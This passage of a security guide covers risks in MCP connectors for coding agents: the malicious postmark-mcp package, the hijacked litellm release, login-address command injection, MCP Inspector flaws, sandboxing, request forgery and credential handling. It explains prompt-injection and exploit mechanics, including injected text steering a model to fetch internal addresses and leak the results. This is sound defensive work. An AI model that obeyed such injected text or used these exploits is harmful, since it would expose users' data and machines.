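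The publisher had copied the code from Postmark's official repository and used the same name. Postmark says it had not published its own server on npm before the incident. Users who checked the code would have found nothing wrong before version 1.0.16, but they could have rejected even the first version by asking Postmark whether the package was genuine.

Koi estimates the damage at 3,000 to 15,000 stolen emails a day but acknowledges that this is a guess. The estimate starts from 1,500 downloads a week and assumes that a fifth of them represent active organizations. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* reports a total of just over 1,643 downloads before the package disappeared from npm. If that total is right, the package can't have typically had 1,500 downloads a week.

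When Koi contacted the developer, he deleted the package from npm. This prevented new installations but left existing copies running. A frozen installation of 1.0.16 would have kept copying emails, so whoever maintains a frozen server also needs to hear about packages that turn out to be malicious.

### What pins, signatures and registries each stop

These cases went wrong at different points, and no single measure covers them all.

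| Measure | What it fixes or checks | Stops | Does not stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version pin | The server's release number | A silent update to `postmark-mcp` 1.0.16 | The `litellm` release, which came in as a dependency |
| Hash-locked dependencies | The exact files of every package | Drift, and new files under an old version number | Code that was already hostile or flawed when someone locked it |
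| Signed release with provenance | Who built the files, and from which source | An upload that bypasses the project's build process | A hostile developer who signs the release |
| Curated registry | Whether a reviewer accepted the server | Impostors and abandoned servers, if the reviewer checks for them | Whatever the reviewer misses |
| Attested admission | A remote server's signed statement and its permitted tools | Unapproved servers and tools | Hostile code behind an approved tool |

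The hashes in a lock file matter because some package systems let a developer replace the files behind an existing version, as Semgrep's *The best free, open-source supply-chain security tool?* points out. The installer can detect the replacement by checking the hash. But a team that created its lock file during the `litellm` attack could have locked in the malicious release, and that release's hash would have matched at every installation.

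**Signed releases** help establish where the files came from. Provenance is a signed record of the source code and build service that produced a release. FutureSearch (2026) found that the malicious `litellm` version had no matching release on GitHub, and concluded that someone had uploaded it directly to PyPI. According to the advisory reproduced by Openwall (2026), the upload followed the exposure of a publishing token through Trivy, a security scanner. An installer that required provenance from the project's usual build would probably have rejected the upload, but this check would not have helped if the attackers had taken over the build itself.

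Users also have to check that a signature belongs to the right publisher. The developer of `postmark-mcp` could have signed all his releases under his own name, and only a check for Postmark's signature would have exposed the package. Many servers may offer no signature, or offer one only for some platforms. Lawrence (2026) reviews her own company's product in *Where Apollo MCP Server Stands on the OWASP MCP Top 10*. She lists signed records for its container images and a signed program for macOS, and advises Linux and Windows users to build the server themselves from a fixed source commit.

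**Curated registries** vary widely in what they check. TrendAI's *Stars Don't Save You* compared security flaws in 9,695 servers with information from four directories, and found that servers with a verification badge had nearly as many flaws on average as those without. TrendAI found the flaws with an automated analysis and checked a random selection by hand. About two fifths of the 4,982 issues were missing authentication, which TrendAI doesn't consider alarming on its own. Some badges only confirm who owns a server, so there was little reason to expect fewer bugs. The result provides little evidence about whether badges keep out impostors, but it shows that a badge can't replace a review of the code.

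Docker goes further in its MCP catalogue, pinning each server to a source commit. AI agents review the changes before the catalogue moves to a newer commit, and a person makes the final decision. A reviewer comparing versions 1.0.15 and 1.0.16 of `postmark-mcp` this way would have had one suspicious line to find. Docker warns that the reviewing agents are vulnerable to prompt injection, for example through comments in the code they read.

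A company can also run its own registry. Help Net Security's *ToolHive* (2026) describes an open-source platform in which an administrator chooses the permitted servers, and the registry signs them and verifies their provenance. ToolHive runs the servers in containers, and it can build a container image from a package registry if none has been published. An image contains the server and its dependencies, so its hash identifies all of them. Each new build may include different dependencies, so the administrator should approve the image's hash as well as the server's name.

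**Attested admission** is a proposed way to decide which servers a host may use. Metere (2026), in *Attested Tool-Server Admission*, describes a version he built for his company's agent software, Enclawed. The server publishes a small signed document at a fixed web address. Before the first tool call, the host checks the signature against keys the operator stored in advance. It also checks that the signer may vouch for the level of sensitive data stated in the document, and that this level is high enough for the task. The host then allows only the tools on the operator's list for that server. For example, the agent can search Gmail messages and write drafts, but the host refuses a request to delete everything, even if the server offers a tool for it.

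The signed document doesn't establish what code a local launch will run. It contains a version number but no hash of the server's code, so an operator could change the code and keep the document. It also requires a web address, which a stdio server normally doesn't have. The check happens before the first tool call, but the malicious `litellm` code ran as soon as Python started. Metere states that admission doesn't stop an approved server from misbehaving within its permitted tools, and `postmark-mcp` misbehaved in this way with a tool for sending email.

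For a local connector, a comparable check would have to run before launch and compare the installed files with a list of hashes the company has signed. The company would create that list when it reviews an update, so it would also control when updates are installed. According to Help Net Security's report on Corelight, a hijacked release may be available for only minutes or hours. A team that waits a day before adopting routine updates would avoid many such releases, and it could still install an urgent security fix sooner after reading the changes.

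## Guarding the local machine against remote servers and web pages

Moving a server off the laptop, as FutureSearch did, keeps the server's own code from running there. But the client still acts on what the server sends and passes some of it to the operating system rather than to the model. If the client doesn't check that data carefully, a remote server can run programs on the laptop that aren't listed in any launch configuration.

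### How a remote server chooses the sign-in page

A remote server with private data usually requires the user to sign in through OAuth. In outline, this happens:

1. The client sends a request, and the server refuses it because the user hasn't signed in.
2. The client asks where to sign in, and the server names an authorization server, the service that handles logins.
3. The client fetches a description of that service, which includes the address of its login page.
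4. The client has the operating system open that address in a browser.
5. The user logs in, and the client receives a token for later requests.

The server's operator controls the answer in the second step, so a hostile operator can name their own service and so choose the address that the client opens. Obsidian Security's *From well-known to Well-Pwned* points out that that address is a good place for a fake login page, since users who trust the server will tend to trust the page too. The company's researchers consider opening the address a bigger danger than the page itself.

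The client also fetches the addresses in the second and third steps from inside the user's network. Model Context Protocol's security guidance warns that a hostile server can supply an internal address, such as that of a database on the same machine or a cloud provider's metadata service. The maintainers recommend that clients require HTTPS, refuse private address ranges and apply the same rules to redirects. Even then, a domain name may resolve to a public address when the client checks it and to an internal one when the client sends the request.

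### From a login address to a command in mcp-remote

Many early clients could only start local servers. Such a client can launch `mcp-remote`, a small program that communicates with it over stdio and relays messages to a remote server. JFrog's *Critical RCE Vulnerability in mcp-remote* (2025) describes how a hostile server could use `mcp-remote` to run commands on the user's machine (CVE-2025-6514).

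`mcp-remote` passed the login address to `open`, a widely used JavaScript package that opens addresses in a browser. On Windows, `open` inserted the address into a command for PowerShell, a Windows shell. PowerShell evaluates certain expressions even inside quoted text, so a server could hide a command in the address for PowerShell to run. JFrog's researchers first used this to start the calculator, then found a form of address that let them run any command with any arguments.

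`mcp-remote` contacted the server as soon as the client launched it, without the user calling a tool or clicking a login button. Claude Desktop launched it when the user saved the configuration or restarted the app.

On macOS and Linux, `open` did not use a shell. A server could still start a program by naming a file instead of a web page, but it had little control over the program's arguments. JFrog did not rule out full command execution on those systems.

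A legitimate server could also be dangerous if the configuration used unencrypted `http`, because an attacker on the same local network could replace its replies. JFrog considers this likely inside companies, where people tend to trust internal servers. Versions 0.0.5 to 0.1.15 have the flaw, and version 0.1.16 fixes it.

### The same mistake in OpenCode

OpenCode is an open-source coding agent from Anomaly. The Hacker News' *OpenCode Flaw Lets Malicious MCP Servers Execute Code During Sign-In* (2026) describes almost the same flaw in versions 1.0.137 to 1.18.32. The flaw affected Windows and the Windows Subsystem for Linux (WSL), which runs Linux programs inside Windows.

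OpenCode also passed the login address to the `open` package. Someone had reported the package's behaviour on Windows as a command-injection risk in 2023. Version 11 fixed it, but OpenCode still used an older release.

Unlike with `mcp-remote`, the developer had to start the sign-in, for instance with `opencode mcp auth`. Adding the server or opening a session was not enough. The security company Pillar Security, which found the flaw, proposed a severity score of 9.8. That seems too high, because under CVSS 3.1 an attack that depends on a user's action can score at most 9.6, the score `mcp-remote`'s flaw received.

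An attacker needed control of a server that the developer had added. The server could have been legitimate when added, since the attacker could have taken it over or acquired its domain later.

### Why a check for https does not stop the command

The usual defence is to accept only addresses that begin with `http` or `https`. OpenCode added this check, but The Hacker News reports that the update to `open` was what closed the hole. The check looks at the beginning of the address, and the command can be anywhere after it:

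```
address from server:   https://login.example.com/ + hidden command
check:                 begins with https?  yes

through a shell:       the shell runs the hidden command
as a separate argument: the browser receives everything as one address
```

When the client starts the browser directly and passes the address as a separate argument, no program looks for commands in the address. The browser may show an error page, but nothing else runs. Separate arguments gave little protection in the launch cases because the attacker could choose the program, but here the client chooses it and the attacker controls only one argument.

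The method fails if the program that receives the argument is itself a shell. Veria Labs' *From MCP to Shell* (2025) documents this in several versions of Claude Code. Version 1.0.53 rejected addresses that did not begin with `http://` or `https://`, then passed the rest to `cmd.exe`, the older Windows command interpreter, and the researchers still injected a command. Version 1.0.54 used PowerShell instead, and they adapted their attack.

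The code in version 1.0.54 was unsafe because it started PowerShell and passed it a command containing the address. A reviewer might have thought it was safe because it passed its arguments as a list and set the shell option to false. Anthropic finally switched to a Windows program that opens addresses without interpreting them as commands. Google fixed the same flaw in Gemini CLI by escaping quotation marks for PowerShell, which Veria Labs says works but is not very robust.

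Clients still need the scheme check because opening an address can be dangerous even without a shell. Obsidian Security found that VS Code and Windsurf could be made to open files on the user's machine through ordinary system functions, which accept many kinds of address besides web addresses. The researchers also demonstrated an attack on VS Code that used a file on a remote share. The operating system often shows a warning first, but some file types did not trigger it.

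| Address sent by the server | Check for a web address | Opening without a shell |
|---|---|---|
| Web address with a hidden command | Accepts it | Prevents the command from running |
| File on the laptop or a network share | Rejects it | May open or run the file |
| `javascript:` address, in a client that runs in a browser | Rejects it | Not relevant |
| Web address of a fake login page | Accepts it | Opens the page |

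The current Model Context Protocol guidance requires clients to accept only web addresses, allow unencrypted `http` only for local development, and never open addresses through a shell. These rules don't stop a fake login page, so the user still has to check the domain before entering a password.

### Is a hostile server outside the threat model?

Pillar Security reported the OpenCode flaw privately on 29 August 2026. Anomaly fixed it on 28 September in version 1.18.33, described the change as a refactor of the browser-launch code, and published no advisory or CVE number. Its security policy places user-configured servers "outside our trust boundary". Pillar asked Anomaly to reconsider and request a CVE. According to Pillar, Anomaly replied that a malicious server falls outside its threat model.

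For a local server, that position is reasonable and matches the MCP maintainers' view of stdio. But Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* still covers flaws in code reachable over a remote transport. Although the policy is about MCP's own kits rather than OpenCode, the same distinction applies. A developer who connects to the chat archive has agreed to receive its answers, not to let the chat company run programs on the laptop.

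OpenCode's *Security* page provides a better argument for Anomaly's position. It states that OpenCode does not sandbox its agent and that permission prompts are not meant to provide isolation. A hostile server might therefore get the agent to run a command through prompt injection anyway. But the model might not follow the injected text, or the user might refuse the command. The sign-in flaw bypassed both the model and the user, and Anomaly could remove it without restricting what the agent does.

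The missing advisory matters whichever side is right about the threat model. *Researchers Warn OpenCode Quietly Patched Critical RCE Flaw* (Poireault, 2026) reports Pillar's warning that vulnerability scanners and dependency alerts will not identify affected installations. A company has to search for OpenCode and compare version numbers itself. A team that reads the changes before each update would have seen only a refactor and had no reason to update quickly.

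### Web pages that contact the laptop

A web page can also reach programs on the laptop without going through an MCP server. Some developer tools listen for web requests on the user's machine, and the browser can send them requests on behalf of any open page.

MCP Inspector, the project's debugging tool, consists of a web page on which the developer tests servers and a local proxy that starts them. The proxy is needed because a web page cannot start a process itself. The security company Tenable, whose researcher Rémy Marot is credited in GitLab's advisory database, found that the proxy accepted a command in a web request and ran it without authentication (CVE-2025-49596). Tenable confirmed this by having the proxy run a ten-second wait.

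All versions before 0.14.1 had the flaw, and attackers could reach the proxy in three ways:

- **From the network.** The proxy listened on all of the machine's network connections, so anyone on the same network could send it a command.
- **From a web page.** A script on a malicious site could make the visitor's browser send the request. The proxy's settings allowed requests from any site.
- **Through DNS rebinding.** The attacker's domain first leads to the attacker's server, which delivers the script. The attacker then changes the domain's record so that it leads to the visitor's own machine. The browser sees the same domain name and treats the local proxy as part of the attacker's site.

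Browsers normally prevent a page from reading replies from another origin (a different combination of scheme, host and port). This gives little protection here because a browser will send many simple requests without first checking whether the target allows them, and an attacker who wants to start a program doesn't need to read the reply.

Developers might not have known that the proxy was running. In *Critical RCE Vulnerability in Anthropic MCP Inspector*, Lumelsky (2025) explains that the `mcp dev` command, recommended in the Python kit's quickstart guide, started it in the background. He reached the proxy from a public web page through the address `0.0.0.0`, which some browsers treated as the local machine. Chromium and Firefox had not fixed this as of June 2025.

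### What each defence leaves open

MCP Inspector 0.14.1 added three defences. The proxy now listens only on the local address, requires a random session token that it creates at startup, and checks the `Origin` and `Host` headers of requests. The `Origin` header identifies the site whose page sent the request, and the `Host` header contains the name the browser used to reach the proxy. With DNS rebinding, that name is still the attacker's domain, so the proxy can recognize the attack.

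| Who sends the request | Local address only | Origin and Host checks | Session token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another machine on the network | Stops it | Little obstacle, since it can forge both headers | Stops it |
| A page from another site | No effect | Stops it | Stops it |
| A page using DNS rebinding | No effect | Stops it | Stops it |
| Another program on the laptop | No effect | Little obstacle | Stops it unless it can read the token |
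| A script inside the tool's own page | No effect | No effect | No effect if the script can read the token |

The last row describes a real attack. Veria Labs found that MCP Inspector opened whatever login address a server supplied, including a `javascript:` address, which makes the browser run a script in the current page. The script could read the session token from the page's address and then send the proxy a request to start any program (CVE-2025-58444). The request came from the permitted page and carried the correct token, so all three defences let it through. Anthropic blocked `javascript:` addresses in the official TypeScript kit, which also protected other clients built on it.

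Origin rules alone did not fully secure OpenCode's local server. According to Security.NL's *Lek in OpenCode laat websites willekeurige code op systeem gebruikers uitvoeren*, versions before 1.0.216 automatically started a local web server without authentication, and any website could use it to run code (CVE-2026-22812). The first fix restricted which sites could connect, but OpenCode still started the server without notifying the user, and other programs that could connect to it could still run code. From version 1.1.10, the server was off by default.

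The simplest protection is to turn off unneeded services. Model Context Protocol recommends the stdio transport for local MCP servers because it opens no network port that a web page could contact. If a server needs to listen for connections, the recommendation is to require a token or use a Unix domain socket with restricted access.

### Tests for a reviewer

A reviewer should run these tests on a disposable machine, with a test server the team controls. The reviewer should also repeat the sign-in tests on every operating system the developers use, because a client that passes on macOS may fail on Windows.

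1. **Check versions.** Look for `mcp-remote` below 0.1.16, OpenCode below 1.18.33 and MCP Inspector below 0.14.1. Lumelsky advises checking each project's own packages as well as the global installation. For the later token theft, check MCP Inspector against the advisory for CVE-2025-58444 too.
2. **Send unusual login addresses.** Have the test server return a file address, a `javascript:` address and an `https` address with a harmless command inside. The client should reject the first two. For the third, it may refuse or open the browser, but the command must not run.
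3. **Read the opening code.** Trace the login address to the process that receives it. Search for `cmd.exe`, `powershell` and packages such as `open`, because a shell option set to false does not rule out a shell.
4. **Name an internal address.** Put the address of a test listener on a private network into the sign-in metadata, first directly and then behind a redirect. The listener should receive no request.
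5. **List the listening ports.** Compare the machine's open ports before and after starting the agent and its debugging tools. Try each new port from a second machine, which should not be able to connect.
6. **Send forged requests.** For each local service, try a missing token, a wrong token, a foreign `Origin` and a foreign `Host`, changing one at a time. Watch the list of running processes as well as the reply, since an error may arrive only after the launch.
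7. **Look for the token.** Search page addresses, logs and the browser history for it, and check that nobody has switched authentication off. MCP Inspector has a setting for that, `DANGEROUSLY_OMIT_AUTH`, which a developer may have enabled once for convenience and forgotten.

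## Confining the launched process and checking that the limits hold

Even a carefully reviewed connector may have a flaw or become malicious after an update. The damage then depends on what its process can reach.

The database connector needs its own program files, a password and the address of one database. Because it runs under the developer's account, it can also reach:

- the developer's home folder, including source code, SSH keys, cloud credentials and the other connectors' launch entries
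- the browser profile, whose cookies may let a thief use accounts the developer is signed in to
- shell startup files, where an added line will run long after the connector is gone
- services that listen only on the laptop, such as test databases and debugging tools
- the company's internal network, and the internet as a place to send whatever it finds

### Account, files and environment

An administrator can start by giving the connector its own user account. The operating system checks the account whenever a process opens a file, so the connector can't read the developer's keys if the key files are closed to other accounts. Some Linux systems, however, leave home folders readable by everyone.

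The client would normally start the connector under the developer's account. To use a separate account, the administrator has to launch the connector through a command such as `sudo`, with a rule that permits only this program, or run it as a separate service. A connector that works on project files then can't reach them until someone gives the new account access to the folder. The separate account doesn't restrict internet traffic or access to the internal network.

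A restricted file view limits the paths a process may read or write, whichever account it runs under. macOS enforces such limits through its built-in Seatbelt framework. On Linux, many tools use bubblewrap, which starts a program with its own view of the file system.

Common defaults restrict writing much more than reading. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* warns that commands in Claude Code's sandbox can by default read the whole computer, including `~/.aws/credentials` and `~/.ssh/`. Cursor's *sandbox.json reference* also lists `~/.ssh` as readable by default. For the database connector, it is better to deny read access to the whole home folder and then allow the few paths the connector needs. This can break a connector that looks for a certificate in the home folder or a package runner that keeps its cache there. A frozen installation avoids the cache problem.

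A sandbox doesn't protect the paths it permits, and write access to them is more dangerous than read access. Anthropic's *Sandboxing* warns against allowing writes to shell startup files or to folders on the program search path, because another process may later run what the connector put there. Write access to the agent's configuration carries a similar risk, because the connector could add an entry that launches a process outside the sandbox.

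A wrapper script can also remove more environment variables than the official kits already do. This may break a connector that relies on a proxy or certificate variable. Secrets stored in files stay readable unless the file rules deny access to them.

### Containers and virtual machines

In a container, the connector can access only the files in its image and any folders the user mounts, so the home folder and browser profile are absent by default. The user needs container software and a suitable image, and the connector can't open the user's browser or documents. The connector can usually still access the network.

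The host's kernel enforces these limits, and every container on the machine shares that kernel, so a kernel flaw can let a process escape its container. *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026), a guide from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), advises against relying on containers as a strong boundary. It suggests adding gVisor or Kata Containers, which put another layer between the process and the host's kernel.

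Users often mount their home folder for convenience, but this removes most of the protection because the connector can again reach the keys and startup files. A read-only mount protects the startup files, but the connector can still copy the keys.

The other is the container service's control socket, a file through which programs send it commands. Docker's service normally runs with administrator rights on the host. A process that can use the socket can tell Docker to start a new container with the host's entire disk mounted, so it doesn't need to break out of its own container. Anthropic says allowing access to `/var/run/docker.sock` effectively grants access to the host.

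A sample configuration in Cursor's reference lets sandboxed commands write to `~/.docker` for container work. That folder can hold credentials for image registries, and some Docker Desktop installations keep the control socket there. A team should check what the folder contains before copying the example.

A virtual machine has its own kernel, so a process would have to get past the software that runs the machine to escape. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* describes this as the strongest separation and rates the setup effort as high. The process can still reach shared folders, permitted network addresses and any secrets inside the machine.

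Which program runs in the virtual machine also matters. Docker Sandboxes puts the coding agent in a small one with its own Docker service. But according to Docker's *MCP gateway*, local stdio servers run on the host, where they can reach host files, the host's network and any credentials they receive. If the developer registers the database connector this way, it runs outside the virtual machine that confines the agent. The agent can also attach any other server registered on the host, unless the developer starts the sandbox with a fixed set of servers.

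### Why outbound traffic needs its own limit

File and network limits depend on each other. A process can send out every secret it can read unless its network access is limited, and if its file access is unrestricted, it may be able to regain network access by changing the system.

A connector without any hostile code can also misuse the network, through server-side request forgery. Many connectors have a tool that takes an address, or part of one, from the model:

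1. The model reads injected text and calls the tool with an internal address.
2. The connector requests that address from inside the company's network, where the attacker can't connect directly.
3. The internal service answers, and the connector returns the answer to the conversation.
4. The model passes the answer on through another tool, such as one that posts comments.

*Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes five recent fixes, all for flaws reported by the independent researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin. Google's MCP Toolbox for Databases neither restricted redirects nor checked the IP addresses it contacted. A crafted path parameter could send its requests to internal services (CVE-2026-14540, versions 0.3.0 to 1.4.0). Google's fix added protection against DNS rebinding and lists of allowed and blocked address ranges.

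JPMorgan's documentation server had two tools for fetching content, but only one checked the domain against an allowlist. The other fetched any address it received. JPMorgan had adapted the server from an AWS project that never fetched addresses supplied by the caller. The database company Weaviate and DINUM, the French government's digital directorate, fixed related flaws.

Google's public advisory confirms the flaw in its toolbox. The details for JPMorgan, Weaviate and DINUM come from Mohiuddin himself. He predicted in May that teams with no shared code would make this mistake, and he regards the fixes as confirmation. The fixes show that very different organizations make it, but judging how common it is would require knowing how many of the servers he examined didn't have the flaw.

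*Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* (Syed, 2026) recommends ways to prevent such requests. It is an individual draft by the same researcher, not an adopted internet standard. The draft also cites public bug reports about a web-fetching server in the MCP project's own repository and about Microsoft's Playwright server, which controls a browser. The Playwright server may have access to the user's browser profile, so a forged request could open internal pages with the user's logins.

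The draft calls for servers to check the resolved IP address at connection time and again after every redirect. It also calls for operators to limit outbound traffic at the operating-system or container level, independently of the server's checks. JPMorgan's case is a good argument for the second measure, since a limit outside the server would have covered both tools.

The network rule for the company's connector should permit the database's address and port and deny everything else, including the internet. Blocking all private addresses would probably block the database too. Several sandboxes filter traffic through web proxies, which many database drivers don't use, so a firewall rule for the connector's account or container may work better.

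Rules based on domain names are weaker. Anthropic explains that Claude Code's proxy reads the requested hostname but doesn't decrypt the traffic, so it can miss domain fronting, in which a program names a permitted host when it connects and asks for a different one inside the encrypted request. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes Codex's DNS check as best effort and recommends controls at a lower layer if an attacker might manipulate DNS.

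Data can also leak through a permitted destination. The hostile `postmark-mcp` package sent its blind copies through the email service it was supposed to use, so a list of approved hosts would not have stopped it.

### Which coding agents confine the server

The Model Context Protocol recommends, but does not require, that clients start local servers in a sandbox with minimal privileges and let the user grant more. Most sandboxes in current coding agents were built for the agent's shell commands.

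| Product | Does its sandbox cover a local server process? | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, built-in sandbox | No | Off by default; no support on native Windows |
| Claude Code, started through the sandbox runtime | Yes, together with the agent | Beta; macOS, Linux and WSL2 |
| VS Code | Yes, for each server that enables it | macOS and Linux only |
| Codex | Documented for commands; test the server | Seatbelt, bubblewrap or a native Windows sandbox |
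| Cursor | Documented for commands; test the server | Reads are broad by default |
| Zed | No; covers the terminal and fetch tools | Sometimes weaker on Windows |
| Docker Sandboxes | No, if the gateway starts it locally | The agent itself is in a virtual machine |

Anthropic confirms Utevsky's finding that servers run outside Claude Code's built-in sandbox. OpenAI's *Sandbox* says Codex's limits apply to "spawned commands", such as package managers and test runners. A server that Codex starts from its configuration might not count as one, so a threat model should assume it is unconfined until a test shows otherwise. Zed, a code editor, currently applies its sandbox to two of its agent's tools.

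Anthropic's sandbox runtime, `srt`, can confine the whole Claude Code process and the servers it starts. In that arrangement, however, the connector shares the agent's permissions, including write access to Claude Code's settings. The runtime also works for a single server, which allows tighter rules. An entry for the frozen database connector could then look like this, with invented paths and the `env` block left out:

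```json
"customer-db": {
  "command": "/usr/local/bin/srt",
  "args": ["--settings", "/opt/connectors/customer-db/limits.json",
           "/opt/connectors/customer-db/bin/customer-db-connector",
           "--schema", "sales"]
}
```

The limits file must be outside every folder the connector can write to. Naming the file explicitly is safer than relying on the default settings file. Anthropic says the runtime won't start if an explicitly named file is missing. If the default file is missing, the runtime starts with its built-in restrictions, so starting without an error doesn't prove that the team's rules loaded.

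VS Code has the most direct support for confining a server. According to its *MCP configuration reference*, a developer sets `sandboxEnabled` to true for a stdio server and adds rules for files and domains. The reference lists rules that deny reading but none that allow it, which suggests the server can read everything not on the deny list. Its example denies only `.ssh`, so a developer who copies it would also need to deny access to cloud credentials and the browser profile.

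Enabling this sandbox also makes VS Code approve the server's tool calls automatically. That is a poor trade for the database connector, since file and domain rules don't restrict what a query does. If the connector's password permits deleting tables, the model could now do so without a prompt. A hostile project might enable the sandbox for its own server to avoid those prompts. The setting is specific to VS Code's configuration format, so an entry moved to the portable `.mcp.json` format loses its sandbox.

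### Acceptance tests

The real connector will probably never try to read an SSH key, so running it normally doesn't test the limits. A tester should replace it with a small program that attempts forbidden actions, launched by the same client with the same wrapper, account and rules. The tests should run on a disposable machine with decoy data. The tester should run them first without limits, because if an action fails even then, its failure under the limits isn't evidence that they work.

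| Test | Without limits | With limits |
|---|---|---|
| Read a decoy key in `~/.ssh` | Prints the key | Access denied, or no such file |
| Read the key through a link in a permitted folder | Prints the key | Fails |
| Contact the team's own internet listener, by name and by IP address | Listener records both requests | Listener records neither |
| Contact a test listener on the internal network | Listener records the request | Listener records nothing |
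| Start a second program that repeats these tests | It succeeds | It doesn't start, or fails every test |
| Ask the Docker service for a list of containers | Prints the list | Fails |
| Add a line to a shell startup file and to `.mcp.json` | Both files change | Neither file changes |
| Run an ordinary query with the real connector | Returns rows | Returns rows |

For the network tests, the listener's record is better evidence than an error message in the program, because a request can reach the listener even when the program doesn't receive the reply.

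The sandbox may let the connector start a second program. Seatbelt and bubblewrap apply their limits to child processes too, so the test is whether the child can do anything its parent can't. The risky case is a program that another service starts on the connector's behalf. On WSL2, for example, Linux passes Windows programs to the Windows host through a socket. Anthropic says its sandbox blocks this, and the tester can check by trying to start the Windows calculator.

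On Linux, a team that uses Anthropic's runtime needs one more write test. The runtime protects files such as `.mcp.json` in the project's main folder, but it builds its list of protected files only at launch, so it may not protect those in a repository created later. The tester should create a new repository during the session and try to write a `.mcp.json` there. If the write succeeds, the team has to review new repositories by hand or deny writes to the folder.

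The tester should also make the sandbox unavailable, for instance by removing bubblewrap from the test machine. The connector should then fail to start. By default, Claude Code's built-in sandbox instead shows a warning and runs commands without limits, unless an administrator has set `failIfUnavailable`.

If the real connector has a tool that fetches addresses, it needs its own test. Syed describes three requests: one to an external host the tester controls, one that redirects to a restricted address, and one directly to a cloud metadata address. Only the first should succeed, and only if the rules permit that host. Syed has tried his scanner on purpose-built test servers but not on production ones, so a scan that finds no problems is weaker evidence than the team's own listener receiving no requests.

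Codex has a command that runs any program under its sandbox, and on macOS the command can log what the sandbox denied. The command helps test the rules for shell commands, but it doesn't show whether Codex applies those rules to a server. The team should repeat all the tests on each operating system it uses and after every client update.

### What logs can and cannot show

Stdio messages never travel over the network, so a network monitor on the laptop can record the connector's traffic to the database but not the tool call that caused it. If that traffic is encrypted, the monitor can record its destination, time and volume but not the query.

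Process monitors can record the command line, the account, the parent process and any programs the connector starts. Some can also record which files the connector opens. These records don't include the stdio messages, so a team that wants to capture them has to add logging to the host application, the server, or a gateway between them. CoSAI recommends recording the prompt, the tool the model selected and the parameters, and suggests using a gateway so that each component doesn't need its own logging.

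These logs would have recorded very different parts of the incidents:

| Event | Process log | Network log | Log of tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| The connector runs a query for the model | The connector is running | Connection to the database | Tool, arguments and result |
| The malicious `litellm` release starts | Thousands of Python processes, and perhaps the files they read | Any upload to an unfamiliar address | Nothing, because no tool call took place |
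| `postmark-mcp` adds a blind copy | Nothing unusual | The usual connection to Postmark | An ordinary request to send an email |

In the last case, the extra recipient would appear only in the email service's records or in decrypted traffic. A team that monitors connectors should therefore compare tool calls with the logs of the services the connectors use.

The server's own log is useful for finding bugs, but it can't prove that a suspicious server behaved properly, because the server may omit entries or write false ones. The host or gateway should keep its own log where the user account that runs the server can't change it. Tamper-evident records of tool calls are within the scope of Model Context Protocol's security group, but for now teams have to arrange them themselves.

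Logging is often off until someone enables it. OpenAI says Codex exports no telemetry by default. Once an administrator turns telemetry on, it includes approval decisions and, for each tool result, the duration, whether the call succeeded and a snippet of the output. For the database connector, that snippet may contain customer records, so the log needs the same access restrictions as the database.

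## Giving connectors credentials

Sandboxing can restrict the database connector to its own files on the laptop, but the connector still needs the database password. Anyone who copies that password can use it from any machine the database accepts connections from, and limits on the connector's process won't stop them.

### The life of a database password

The password is a static key, a long-lived secret that works for whoever holds it until somebody revokes it. In the running example, it passes through these stages:

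| Stage | What happens | Who or what can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Creation | An administrator creates a database login and sends the password to the developer | The administrator, and the chat or email service that carried it |
| Storage | The developer pastes it into the `env` block | Programs under the developer's account, backups, and everyone with the repository if the file is committed |
| Launch | The client copies it into the connector's environment | The client, all code in the connector, and programs the connector starts |
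| Use | The connector logs in | The database, or an impostor if the connector doesn't check whom it is talking to |
| Logging | An error message or crash report may include it | Everyone with access to the logs |
| Revocation | The administrator changes the password | Old copies still exist but no longer open new connections |

The model doesn't normally see the password, because the client gives it directly to the connector's process. But the password can still enter the conversation during ordinary use. If the developer asks why the connector won't start, the agent may open the configuration file. The connector may also put its full connection string into an error message, which comes back as a tool result. The host then sends the password to the model provider with every later call and may save it in the session history. The model can also copy it into the arguments of another connector's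 tool. Deleting the message doesn't remove those copies, so the developer should replace the password.

Copies of credentials also end up in systems that people don't think of as key stores. Kilo, which makes the coding agent Kilo Code, used an outside supplier, Metabase, to analyse its data. Anaconda (2026), which had recently acquired Kilo, reported that an incident at Metabase exposed the Slack access tokens of a small group of Kilo's Slack bot users. Kilo invalidated the tokens, and those users had to reactivate the bot. Revoking a shared database password disconnects every developer who uses it, which is a good reason to give each of them a separate login.

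### How much safer is an OAuth token?

The chat archive uses OAuth, so the client receives an access token after the developer signs in. The token can have an expiry time, an audience (the service that should accept it) and scopes (the rights it grants). If the token lasts an hour and permits only searching, a thief who steals it can search the archive until it expires but can't use it at the code host. A thief who steals the database password can do everything the login permits until an administrator notices.

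The difference may be smaller in practice, because many clients also hold a refresh token, which they exchange for new access tokens without asking the user again. A thief who copies both tokens may keep access well beyond the hour.

The scopes may also be broader than the task requires. Model Context Protocol guidance advises servers to start with a few low-risk scopes and ask for more when an operation needs them. But if a server's first refusal names no scopes, the client requests every scope the server lists. The maintainers reason that a general-purpose client can't judge which scopes it needs, and that the user can decide on the consent page. Yet the same guidance describes the theft of a token obtained this way as an attack scenario, and warns that users abandon consent pages with long lists. Clients should also add newly required scopes to those they requested before, so a token's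 rights tend to grow. A reviewer should therefore inspect the scopes the client holds after a few weeks of use.

A breach at the hosting company Vercel is a reminder that OAuth access can remain active after people forget they granted it. According to Trend Micro's timeline, an attacker used OAuth access belonging to Context.ai, a third-party AI tool, to get into a Vercel employee's Google Workspace account in late 2024 or early 2025. Vercel published its bulletin in April 2026. From Vercel's internal systems, the attacker could read customers' environment variables unless the customer had marked them as sensitive (Trend Micro, 2026). A threat model should list the outside tools with OAuth access to company accounts, and someone should remove any that are no longer in use.

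### What MCP requires for each transport

MCP's authorization specification describes an OAuth sign-in for HTTP transports. Under the specification, stdio implementations should take their credentials from the environment instead. It doesn't prescribe how a secret gets into the environment, so the launch configuration need not contain it. A wrapper script can fetch the secret from somewhere safer and set the variable just before starting the connector.

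Authorization is optional for HTTP servers too, and some servers accept a static key in a request header. Connecting over HTTP therefore doesn't guarantee a short-lived token.

The 2026-07-28 revision made three changes to the OAuth rules that matter here, according to the changelog from Model Context Protocol:

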